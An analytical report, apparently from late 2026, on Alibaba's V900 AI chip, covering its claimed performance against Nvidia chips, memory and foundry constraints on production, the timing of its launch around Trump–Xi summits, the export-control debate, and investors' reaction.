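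Chinese companies' behaviour shows how much they value Nvidia's platform. AsiaOne describes the H200 as particularly useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software, in ways that Chinese chips have yet to match. The RTX PRO 5500 is stronger evidence, because companies ordered millions despite its unimpressive specifications. Shortage explains part of this demand, since companies that can't get enough chips will take what they can. But a card with 84 GB of ordinary graphics memory would be much less attractive if it didn't run CUDA.

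### Does "most powerful in China" survive?

Alibaba's claim would hold for computing speed if the H20 were the only Nvidia chip in the comparison. That comparison was reasonable in 2025, but it was out of date by the time Eddie Wu spoke, because the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent a month earlier.

The claim is unproven against the H200. The V900 has more memory, faster links and an FP4 mode, and it is part of a much larger supernode. But as far as anyone outside Alibaba can tell, the two chips perform about equally at FP8 and 16-bit precision, and the H200 has better software. Chinese companies were already using the H200 in 2026, before the V900 went on sale.

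The claim is false if smuggled Blackwell chips count. The sellers' prices don't specify a model, but the B300 and the slightly older B200 both reach 4.5 PFLOPS at FP8, which is above the highest estimate for the V900. One working chip in a Chinese data centre would make the English wording false, and there are almost certainly more. Alibaba could fairly reply that companies don't base their plans on smuggled servers at $3 million each. Its claim would then be that the V900 is the most powerful chip Chinese companies can legally buy in quantity, which is more plausible, especially while Beijing keeps the H200s in Hong Kong.

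## How many V900s can be made

A chip's contribution to a country's computing power is its speed multiplied by the number made. One V900 equals about 1.06 Nvidia H100s at the best guess for its speed, so 30,000 of them would add about 32,000 H100-equivalents and 500,000 would add about 530,000. Estimates of the V900's speed differ by a factor of about three, while estimates of how many Alibaba can get in 2027 differ by a factor of nearly ten.

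US limits on finished chips don't restrict the V900, because Alibaba designs it and needs no American licence to use it in China. They probably increase demand for it, since Chinese companies that can't buy or rent Nvidia chips have more reason to use domestic ones. The controls that affect how many V900s can be made are those on the lithography machines that print the processor and on the HBM that sits beside it.

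### The processor

SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects this to limit it to roughly 5–7 nm class processes until at least the end of the decade. These names label manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means denser transistors. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. To reach these densities with older machines, SMIC has to print some layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs.

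A designer can compensate with larger dies, but defects make them expensive. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. Two of these have the same area as one 800-square-millimetre die, so splitting the chip in two gives nearly three times as many chips per wafer, minus any lost in joining the halves. Huawei seems to have reasoned this way with the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C had two of about 665.

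Alibaba hasn't named the V900's foundry. SMIC is the obvious candidate because TSMC is largely closed to Alibaba, and Eddie Wu's remarks on the November earnings call also hint at SMIC. He referred to T-Head's "domestic chips" and to a domestic supply chain for computing power, according to *吴泳铭：平头哥自研AI芯片加速放量，承载内外部模型训练等需求* in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026). It would be odd to describe a chip made in Taiwan that way, though "domestic" may refer only to the design.

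If SMIC does make the V900, T-Head has to compete with Huawei for its capacity. T-Head may not need many wafers, but that depends on the V900's die size, which is unknown. If each chip has two 400-square-millimetre dies and the yield is 35%, a standard 300 mm wafer would produce about 25 V900s, so 100,000 chips would take 4,000 wafers. With two 800-square-millimetre dies per chip, they would take about 25,000 wafers.

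### The memory

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024 to prepare for US controls. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. After that, Chinese designers will depend on smuggled memory and two domestic manufacturers, China's largest memory maker CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

Chinese companies have been slow to produce HBM. CXMT reportedly delayed its HBM3, the generation after the 810E's HBM2e, to the second half of 2026 (Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume on 25 November, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei was nevertheless shipping its own HBM, without naming the source.

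Alibaba hasn't named the V900's memory supplier either, but CXMT is a credible candidate. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a faster version of HBM3. T-Head and its Chinese rival Cambricon were already testing it with their processors and could use it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. In risk production, a factory makes chips before it has finished proving the process.

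The V900's memory size fits this account. HBM3E comes in stacks of 24 GB or 36 GB, and six stacks of 36 GB make 216 GB. T-Head's earlier chips fit the same pattern, since the 810E's 96 GB is six times 16 GB and the M890's 144 GB is six times 24 GB. T-Head appears to have kept six stacks and increased the capacity of each. At HBM3E's top speed of about 1.2 TB/s a stack, the V900 would have a memory bandwidth of 7.4 TB/s, well above the H200's 4.8 TB/s and close to the B300's 8 TB/s, though CXMT's first stacks may be slower.

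The memory stacks may also be smaller. A 36 GB stack needs 12 layers, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing stacks of eight. Six eight-layer stacks would give the V900 only 144 GB, no more than its predecessor. Huawei probably ran into the same problem, which would explain why it lists a 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT alongside the 144 GB one.

T-Head may have another source of HBM. Peddie lists the M890's memory as HBM3, but the stockpile was largely HBM2E in 16 GB stacks, which would suit the 810E but not the M890. If CXMT wasn't making HBM3 in volume either, T-Head must have got the M890's memory elsewhere in 2026, and might be able to do so again for the V900.

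The V900 may also not use HBM at all. 赵 describes its 216 GB only as 显存, the general Chinese word for graphics memory. Huawei has already avoided HBM in the Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR, but LPDDR is much slower than HBM.

### Epoch AI's model of Chinese production

Epoch AI's September 2026 model is the most detailed public estimate of these limits. It covers Huawei, but its memory figures also show roughly how much memory is left for other chipmakers.

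The model works out how many chips each source of memory could support. For the old stockpile, it starts with 13 million stacks of 16 GB, or 208 million GB, and assumes that Huawei got 80%. It then subtracts the memory in the Ascends Huawei had already made, allowing for the loss of a fifth in packaging. That leaves about 45 million GB at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 adds 150,000. The full estimate for 2026 is:

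| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

By the same model, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Its chips are also far faster than Huawei's, so the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers. Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million H100s and Huawei's to 880,000, under 4% of Nvidia's total. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei.

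The total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on what Huawei expects to ship, but the breakdown is less certain. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per GB. For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year, and that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

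Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output in 2026 is only 6% of Nvidia's, so the broad conclusion holds. Downing reports that nobody in China had HBM in volume by late November, which suggests that the estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM may be too high.

### How many V900s the memory allows

In the model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's, which is a tenth of CXMT's. Its 240,000 Ascend 950DTs have 96 GB each, or 23 million GB together. That is enough to work out CXMT's output and what it leaves for other designers:

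CXMT's output = 23.0 million GB ÷ (0.75 + 0.10) = 27.1 million GB

Left for others = 25% of 27.1 million GB = 6.8 million GB

Each V900 needs 216 GB, so 6.8 million GB would supply about 31,000 chips. A cluster of 500,000 chips, the maximum in Alibaba's design, would need 108 million GB, four times CXMT's total output in 2026.

The V900 doesn't enter mass production until 2027, when CXMT should have much more memory to sell. Epoch AI uses estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. It expects that rate to reach 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. With the five-month lag, chips finished in 2027 will contain memory from wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If production rises steadily between the year-end figures, that is about 385,000 wafers, or 3.6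 times as many as for chips finished in 2026.

CXMT's usable output would then be about 99 million GB. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall to 70%, which leaves 30 million GB, enough for 137,000 V900s. About 55,000 of those would be finished in the first half of the year.

This is a ceiling for T-Head under the model, because it leaves no HBM for T-Head's own M890 or for Cambricon, Biren and Baidu, which also want it. It would equal about 145,000 H100s, a sixth of what Huawei makes in 2026 with slower chips. A 500,000-chip cluster would need more than CXMT's entire HBM output for 2027, including Huawei's share. Even if T-Head got all the HBM that Huawei left in 2027 and 2028, it could make only about 440,000 V900s.

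Memory looks like a tighter limit on production than processors. The figures imply that each CXMT wafer yields about 256 GB of memory that ends up in a working chip, slightly more than one V900 needs. To supply 100,000 V900s, CXMT would have to start about 84,000 wafers, while SMIC would have to start 4,000 to 25,000.

Several of the assumptions could easily be wrong, and each changes the 2027 total:

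| Assumption for 2027 | V900s |
|---|---|
| T-Head gets a third of what Huawei leaves | 46,000 |
| CXMT's expansion runs six months late | 84,000 |
| T-Head gets everything Huawei leaves | 137,000 |
| Huawei's share falls to 50% | 228,000 |
| CXMT reaches 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and stays there | 236,000 |
| The V900 uses LPDDR, and T-Head gets as much as Huawei used for the 950PR in 2026 | 444,000 |

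Except in the first row, T-Head gets all the memory available to Huawei's rivals.

The figure of 60,000 wafers comes from a May blog post, Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), which said CXMT was moving about a fifth of its capacity to HBM3. The figure is twice SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2026, and it looks optimistic given the reported delays and the lack of volume production in November. CXMT also had a good reason not to hurry, since prices for ordinary memory were rising steeply and it could sell all it made without having to stack it.

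Better yields would help as much as more wafers. If CXMT got twice as much usable memory from each wafer, the 137,000 would become 274,000. But Tom's Hardware warned in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that stacking and packaging could limit the supply of Chinese HBM even when the memory dies are available.

A second domestic supplier could eventually ease the shortage. YMTC, which makes flash memory, plans to devote half of a new plant to DRAM, the memory used in HBM. It also plans to use its packaging skills to make HBM with local partners (Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*). One of its suppliers called good HBM from YMTC a matter of time, so large quantities seem unlikely in early 2027.

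Smuggled and stockpiled HBM would change the V900 total less. Epoch AI assumes that designers other than Huawei get a fifth of all smuggled HBM. Based on its estimate of smuggling in 2026, that share would be about 1.9 million GB, enough for 9,000 V900s. Any HBM that T-Head still has from the old stockpile is probably in 16 GB stacks, and six of those would give a V900 less than half its advertised memory.

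### T-Head's record

T-Head has already made far more chips than this arithmetic might suggest. By May 2026, it had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips to over 400 customers in more than 20 industries, including China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and SPD Bank (Cheng, 2026, *Alibaba unveils new AI chip*). Peddie attributes all 560,000 to the M890, but Alibaba's figure covers the whole Zhenwu series, and T-Head had only just launched the M890. Nearly all the chips shipped must therefore have been older models, presumably 810Es.

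TrendForce put T-Head's total shipments at 470,000 chips in February, so the company shipped about 90,000 in the next three months, a pace of 360,000 a year. Caixin Global reported that orders for the 810E had exceeded supply for a year.

At six stacks each, 560,000 810Es need 3.4 million stacks of HBM. Epoch AI's model leaves 2.6 million stacks of the 2024 stockpile for all designers other than Huawei. T-Head may have bought some memory earlier, when that was still legal, or Huawei may have got less than 80% of the stockpile. Either way, T-Head has obtained more memory than the model predicts, which is a reason to take the higher estimates for the V900 seriously.

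A V900 needs 2.25 times as much memory as an 810E. The HBM in a year's supply of 810Es, at the early 2026 pace, would be enough for only 160,000 V900s. To make 360,000 V900s a year, T-Head would need 78 million GB of HBM, nearly 80% of CXMT's estimated output for 2027.

In September, Eddie Wu promised that T-Head's annual shipments of AI chips would rise substantially, but T-Head could meet that promise by making more M890s. In November he gave no quantity for the V900 but said that clusters of V900 supernodes were due to be in commercial use at scale in the second quarter of 2027, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型* (2026). The memory supply might allow 55,000 V900s by midyear, enough to fill about 50 supernodes, so that schedule is feasible if T-Head gets most of the memory that Huawei leaves.

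Production in 2027 seems most likely to total between 50,000 and 250,000 V900s. The upper end requires either faster expansion at CXMT or a supplier that outsiders don't know about. Switching to LPDDR could raise the total, but it would make the V900 much worse at producing answers.

### Who will get them

Outside commercial customers were using more than 60% of T-Head's chips in early 2026, TrendForce reported, citing EE Times China. According to Alibaba's May financial report, over 100,000 of the chips were on Alibaba Cloud's public platform, where more than 30 carmakers and self-driving companies were using them for research (SMM's *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026)). The two figures overlap because companies that rent chips from Alibaba Cloud are also commercial customers.

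Alibaba plans to supply the V900 and T-Head's other flagship chips first to its own model development and to a few close partners, Eddie Wu said in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). For inference, Alibaba will buy more chips of other kinds, including some from other Chinese designers. Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips only after 2027.

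His forecasts for the cloud business also suggest that V900s will be scarce at first. Cloud revenue grew 53% in the quarter to September, but he expects growth of 30% to 45% in the financial year that starts in April 2027, and a return to more than 50% only in the second half of 2028. He also said Alibaba might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres, according to the blog post *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026). The post attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips, because the new US rule reduces the foreign supply before T-Head can replace it.

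## The launch in the week of the Trump–Xi talks

Alibaba unveiled the V900 five days after Huawei presented its own new chips and one day before President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington. Some observers took the timing of such announcements as a message to the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | At a state dinner in Beijing, Trump invites Xi to the White House on 24 September |
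| 17 September | Huawei presents the Ascend 960 in Shanghai |
| 22 September | Alibaba unveils the V900 in Hangzhou |
| 23 September | Xi arrives in the United States |
| 24 September | Trump and Xi meet at the White House |
| 15–16 November | The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to American chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Alibaba Cloud repeats its claim about the V900 |

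Xi's arrival and the White House meeting were still plans on the day of Alibaba's launch, but both went ahead on schedule. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) dates the state visit to 23–25 September, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) confirms that the two presidents met at the White House on the 24th.

### Who saw a message in the timing

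The clearest comment on timing came from George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, who told the Associated Press (AP) that Huawei's launch so soon before Xi's visit "underscores Beijing's confidence and ambition in technology and innovation". ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) carried the remark on 17 September, before Alibaba's launch, so Chen wasn't talking about the V900. He also didn't say that anyone had picked the date for effect.

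On the day of Alibaba's launch, Chan reported for AP that some analysts thought recent Chinese advances in AI were giving Beijing more leverage in the talks. Chan didn't name them, and their remark covered Chinese AI in general. The V900 wouldn't be on sale for months, so it can have been only a small part of what they had in mind.

The leverage argument depends on how much Chinese companies need Nvidia chips. If they need them badly, Washington's permission to buy them is a valuable concession, and better domestic chips make it less valuable. Versions of this argument were circulating well before September. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were saying the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

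But a show of strength can also backfire. Chen thought Huawei's rapid progress would make the US more anxious about the AI race, and an anxious government is more likely to tighten its controls than to relax them in a deal.

The V900 launch was also a poor way to impress Washington, because Alibaba gave no speed for the chip. American officials could have learned much more from Huawei, which publishes its figures. Zhang's article in the state-run Global Times presented the V900 as a step towards self-reliance under US export controls and didn't mention the summit either. The omission is only weak evidence against a deliberate signal, since readers in Washington could connect the launch to the summit themselves.

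### Two September conferences

AP described both events as annual conferences, and their dates in earlier years support an ordinary explanation for the timing:

| Year | Main keynote at Huawei Connect | Main keynote at Alibaba's Apsara |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 September | 31 October |
| 2024 | 19 September | 19 September |
| 2025 | 18 September | 24 September |
| 2026 | 17 September | 22 September |

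Huawei has held its keynote on the third Thursday of September three years in a row. Alibaba started holding its keynote in September more recently, but still two years before this summit. In both 2024 and 2025, the two keynotes fell between 18 and 24 September, so a summit on 24 September was always likely to come within days of both.

Trump proposed the date. It coincided with the United Nations General Assembly, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) by the Washington think tank CSIS.

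The companies still had four months to adjust their plans. Alibaba held its keynote on 22 September, two days earlier than in 2025. The 2025 date would have clashed with the White House meeting, and Alibaba may have wanted to avoid that, but it had also moved the keynote by five days the year before, when there was no such summit. The summit could have influenced the date only if Alibaba chose it after Trump issued his invitation on 14 May.

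A company can also keep its usual date and change what it announces. Both companies announced at their conferences that they were bringing chips forward, Alibaba by two quarters and Huawei by three. These changes are the best evidence for deliberate signalling, because they became public after the invitation and made China's progress look faster. But there was also a strong commercial reason to promise earlier delivery, as there is whenever customers are short of chips and a rival is promising the same. Huawei had recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times.

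Evidence of coordination would include a ministry asking the companies to make their announcements that week, one of the companies moving its conference after 14 May, or officials citing the chips in the talks. It would also be suspicious if the new release dates had slipped soon after the summit, but in November Alibaba Cloud was still promising the V900 for the first quarter of 2027.

Alibaba Cloud made that November statement on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Alibaba also reported its quarterly results that day, which would explain the timing. With four Trump–Xi meetings planned for 2026, about one day in six falls within a week of one of them, so some coincidences are likely. The usual conference calendar is enough to explain the September dates.

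### What the September talks produced

The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in which officials would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. According to Xinhua's list of outcomes, the "next exchange" was due in November. That wording suggests an earlier round had taken place, probably the talks that the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described, which would have been the first under the Trump administration.

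None of the eight items on Xinhua's list mentions chips or export controls. The White House's statement, as summarised in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), covered tariffs, coal, fentanyl ingredients and American concerns about supplies of Chinese rare earths, which Beijing had put under export controls in 2025. The summary has no item on American chips.

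The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), this postponed the hard questions, including technology restrictions, to the next round of negotiations.

Chips were unlikely to feature in the trade agreements, because the governments had designed their new Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that this left advanced semiconductors and export controls "outside the room". Trump and Xi may have discussed chips privately, but any leverage the launches gave Beijing did not produce a published concession on them.

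### New restrictions, then Shenzhen

The US tightened its policy before the next meeting. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia.

The V900 is unlikely to have prompted it. Congress had been pressing for such limits since 2025, when Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill on remote access that has since passed the House. A more immediate cause was the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Singapore-based company provides computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

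The rule also reflected a dispute inside the US government. The Commerce Department issued it, but according to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly described disagreements with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but later played down those disagreements.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disagreements over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chen, who was in the city, told Ng that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips. American officials had said beforehand that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

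The leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific account, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried a Reuters report of his remarks.

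Bessent also said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". It isn't clear from the report whether Trump took this line with Xi or only within his own government. The meeting did not raise the limit on what Nvidia may sell to China.

The V900 doesn't appear in Xinhua's list, AP's summary of the White House statement or the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks. Bessent came closest to mentioning it when he said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Xi praised China's large AI models and start-ups in a speech in Shenzhen the day before the meeting, but he didn't mention chips in the passage Stan quotes.

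### Are the controls working?

The September launches fed a longer-running American argument about export controls, though most of the comment concerned Huawei or Chinese AI as a whole.

One side thinks China's progress shows that American export controls are failing. AP wrote that Huawei's new products highlighted a narrowing gap with the United States. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, also saw the gap narrowing because Chinese companies were making up for weaker chips with better packaging, faster networks and larger systems. The controls may even help Chinese designers by removing their strongest competitor. Zhang cites a Bernstein Research projection that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall to about 8% in 2026, while Huawei's will rise to about 50%. The controls only partly explain Nvidia's projected decline, because Beijing has also kept out most of the H200s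 that Washington was willing to license.

Bessent's remark that China is many years behind is the main argument of the opposing case, and it is fairly accurate for the V900's arithmetic speed. The best guess is that the chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, more than four years before the V900 will reach the market. The lag is shorter for memory capacity, where the V900 beats the newer H200.

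Even the Global Times article supports part of this case. The Chinese analyst Ma Jihua told the newspaper that China still had major bottlenecks in chip-design software and in the most advanced lithography machines, which the controls keep out of the country. Huawei's 60% price rise is also consistent with the case, since a company that could make as many chips as it wanted would have less reason to raise prices that much.

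Many members of Congress instead conclude that the controls are too weak. Lawler called remote access a tool for sidestepping them. If Chinese companies train their best models on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, the quality of those models is evidence of loopholes and reveals little about how good Chinese chips are.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as a single policy. The limits on finished chips bring Huawei and T-Head customers, while the limits on machines and memory hold down their output. The V900 is consistent with both effects. It may match the H200 in arithmetic speed, which would show that T-Head can still improve its designs quickly. But 250,000 V900s, the top of the likely range for 2027, would equal only about 265,000 H100s, or just over 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

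Nvidia was far ahead before the controls began in 2022, so the size of the gap doesn't prove that they caused it. HBM supply is a more direct test of their effect, because the stockpile from before the US ban is running out. If CXMT can replace that stockpile quickly in 2027, the ban will have delayed Chinese chipmakers by a year or two. Otherwise, the shortage will limit them for much longer, however good their designs are.

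## What investors and analysts made of it

Alibaba's shares rose as much as 5% during trading in Hong Kong on 22 September after the company presented the V900, according to BFM Bourse's *Alibaba fait décoller son titre avec une puce IA*. The gain at the close may have been smaller.

### Separating the shares from the market

Technology shares tend to rise and fall together, so part of any day's move usually has nothing to do with the company. Analysts subtract that part:

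unexplained move = share's move − (sensitivity × index's move)

The sensitivity, or beta, is how much the share typically moves when the index moves 1%. Analysts estimate it from months of daily prices.

The Hang Seng Tech index, which tracks 30 large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, closed at 4,423.29 the day before the launch, according to 东方财富网's *9月21日港股收盘* (2026). The day after the launch, it fell 59.14 points to 4,379.07, according to 东方财富网's *9月23日港股收盘* (2026). It must therefore have closed at 4,438.21 on launch day, up 0.34%.

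With an assumed sensitivity of 1.2, the index accounts for 0.4 percentage points of Alibaba's 5% move, which leaves 4.6%. The assumption hardly affects the result because the index barely moved. A sensitivity of 0.5 would leave 4.8%, and a sensitivity of 2 would leave 4.3%.

The 4.6% figure is still an upper limit, because it compares Alibaba's high with the index's close. Alibaba is also part of the index, so if it made up about 8% of the index and closed 5% higher, it would have lifted the index by 0.4% on its own, more than the index rose. Either Alibaba closed below its high or the other companies fell slightly overall.

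The same method shows how much the shares were moving anyway that week:

| Date | Alibaba | Hang Seng Tech | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September | +4% | +2.2% | +1.4% |
| 21 September | +3.0% | +0.4% | +2.5% |
| 22 September (launch) | Up to +5% | +0.3% | Up to +4.6% |
| 25 September (morning) | −3% | −2.5% | About 0 |

Chip shares rose sharply on 18 September, the day after Huawei presented the Ascend 960. Iluvatar CoreX gained more than 11% and the foundry Hua Hong more than 4%, according to 钛媒体's *港股收评：恒科指大涨2.2%* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi all rose on 21 September, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒指涨1.18%重回25000点* (2026). At their high on launch day, Alibaba's shares were about 12.5% above their 17 September close, and more than half of that gain came before Eddie Wu spoke.

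Some investors may have bought before the conference because they expected good news, in which case the launch-day figure leaves out part of the conference's effect. On 21 September the American bank Citi issued a 30-day positive view on Alibaba, arguing that any good surprise at the Apsara conference could lift the shares after a weak spell for the sector (中金在线's *花旗：阿里巴巴-W(09988)云栖大会或有正面惊喜 开立30日短期正面观点* (2026)).

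### Other news on the same day

Even the unexplained 4.6% can't be credited to the chip alone, because Eddie Wu announced the 20-gigawatt data-centre target and models with up to 10 trillion parameters in the same speech. Separating the effects of the three announcements would require matching minute-by-minute share prices to the speech. Even then, the effects would be hard to separate, because a bigger data-centre plan is worth more to a company that can supply its own chips. Most of the V900's specifications were also already known by then.

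The summit is a less likely explanation. Hong Kong shares rose on 21 September after the two governments confirmed the meeting, and investors were waiting to see whether it would produce a deal on trade or AI, according to Now財經台's *【港股後市】觀望「習特會」 恒指升至25300點或遇阻* (2026). But hopes for the summit should have lifted other technology shares too, and the index hardly rose on launch day.

The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Alibaba was worth about HK$2.2 trillion in late August, so a 4.6% gain was roughly HK$100 billion, or $13 billion. If Alibaba made 250,000 V900s in 2027, the top of the likely range, they would be worth $7.5 billion before any costs, at $30,000 each (the price assumed earlier for an H200). For the chip to justify the whole gain, investors would have had to count several years of profit from it and its successors.

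### The gain did not last

Alibaba was among the biggest fallers in the main Hang Seng index on 23 September. InfoQuest's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นฮ่องกง* (2026) attributed the market's fall to profit-taking in technology shares and caution before the summit. Two days later Alibaba fell more than 3% during the morning, about what would be expected from the index's 2.5% drop and the stock's usual sensitivity to the index (东方财富网, *港股跳水！内房股走低 科网股集体走弱 阿里巴巴跌超2%*, 2026). The Hang Seng Tech index ended September nearly 8% lower, according to 中金在线's *港股9月收官* (2026).

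By 27 November Alibaba was trading at HK$84.95, about a quarter below its HK$112.50 close on 24 August. The shares had very probably lost their launch-day gain. They would have kept it only if they had been below about HK$85 on the eve of the launch, and the index had fallen much less than that by then.

The later fall is weak evidence about the V900, because the whole sector was falling. The Hang Seng Tech Index lost 18% between launch day and 27 November, even after a 6.45% jump on the last day, when China's government promised to support the capital markets. Faisal (2026), in *Hong Kong AI Stocks Roar Back*, attributed the earlier selling of AI developers' shares to worries about US chip restrictions and high valuations.

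That last day also shows how easily market reports attribute a move to a cause. 中金在线's *港股异动丨多重催化助推！阿里巴巴拉升涨近3%* (2026) linked Alibaba's rise of nearly 3% to a new Guangdong province plan to narrow the gap with the world's best chips in single-chip computing performance. But with a sensitivity of 1.2 to the index, Alibaba should have risen by nearly 8% on the index's jump alone. If the shares closed where they were at the time of the report, they did much worse than expected.

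### What the analysts said

Analysts who discussed the technology were more cautious than the launch-day buyers. Neil Shah, a vice president at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, told Chan that using extra computing power to make up for chip limits "helps China stay strong ...". This is an argument for large clusters, and it assumes that the individual chips are weaker. His colleague Parv Sharma discussed the gap between China and the United States in AI and chipmaking. Neither ranked the V900 against Huawei's chips in the remarks Chan quoted.

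Jon Peddie, who runs a graphics chip consultancy, thought Alibaba had not disclosed enough to compare the V900 directly with Nvidia's current products. In *Alibaba builds its own AI stack*, Peddie (2026) found the complete system more interesting than the chip. He thought Alibaba could build commercially useful systems without matching Nvidia on every specification if thousands of V900s work together efficiently. He also gave more weight to the 560,000 Zhenwu chips already delivered than to any comparison of peak speeds, though nearly all of them were older models.

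理財周刊 made the sharpest criticism of the missing speed figure. Comparing Alibaba with Huawei, it said that the company disclosing the least was making the loudest claims. It also warned that architecture diagrams can raise a share price the day after a launch but can't produce chips. The magazine writes for Taiwanese investors and was particularly concerned that they might buy TSMC shares on the theory that TSMC would make the V900, though there was no public evidence for this. It did see value in the larger supernode.

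Alibaba's shares jumped 12% on 8 July, their best day of the year in Hong Kong to that point, with investors excited about T-Head's chips and AI revenue. Brokers were mostly interested in earnings. UBS and Jefferies forecast that Alibaba's revenue growth would rise from 3% to 9%, according to *Why Alibaba shares just scored their strongest gains in Hong Kong* (Feng, 2026). The Hang Seng Tech index rose 4.97% the same day (第一财经, *港股收盘｜恒生科技指数涨4.97% 阿里巴巴涨超12%*, 2026), so the wider market probably accounted for about half of the jump. Still, T-Head was already part of the case for buying Alibaba more than two months before the V900 launch.

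Analysts' employers have commercial interests that may affect their judgements. Brokers earn commissions when clients trade, and their banks compete for work on share sales, including any by T-Head. Research firms such as Counterpoint and Peddie's sell their services to the technology industry. These interests don't make the judgements wrong, but a bank has more to gain from being enthusiastic about Alibaba than from pointing out that a speed figure is missing.

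### What the chip could be worth to Alibaba

The simplest business case is cheaper computing. A cloud company that designs its own chips doesn't pay another designer's profit margin, but it has to cover the design costs and needs enough volume to spread them over. 理財周刊 compares the approach with Google's, which designs AI chips called TPUs, uses them for its own services and rents them to cloud customers. Alibaba has similarly large internal demand from its Qwen models, shopping recommendations and cloud services.

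Alibaba hasn't published what a V900 costs to make, so outsiders can't calculate the saving. Saving $10,000 a chip on 100,000 chips, for example, would come to $1 billion, about 2% of the $53 billion Alibaba has committed to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. While chips are scarce, having more of them is probably worth more than the saving, because Alibaba can rent out computing power it wouldn't otherwise have.

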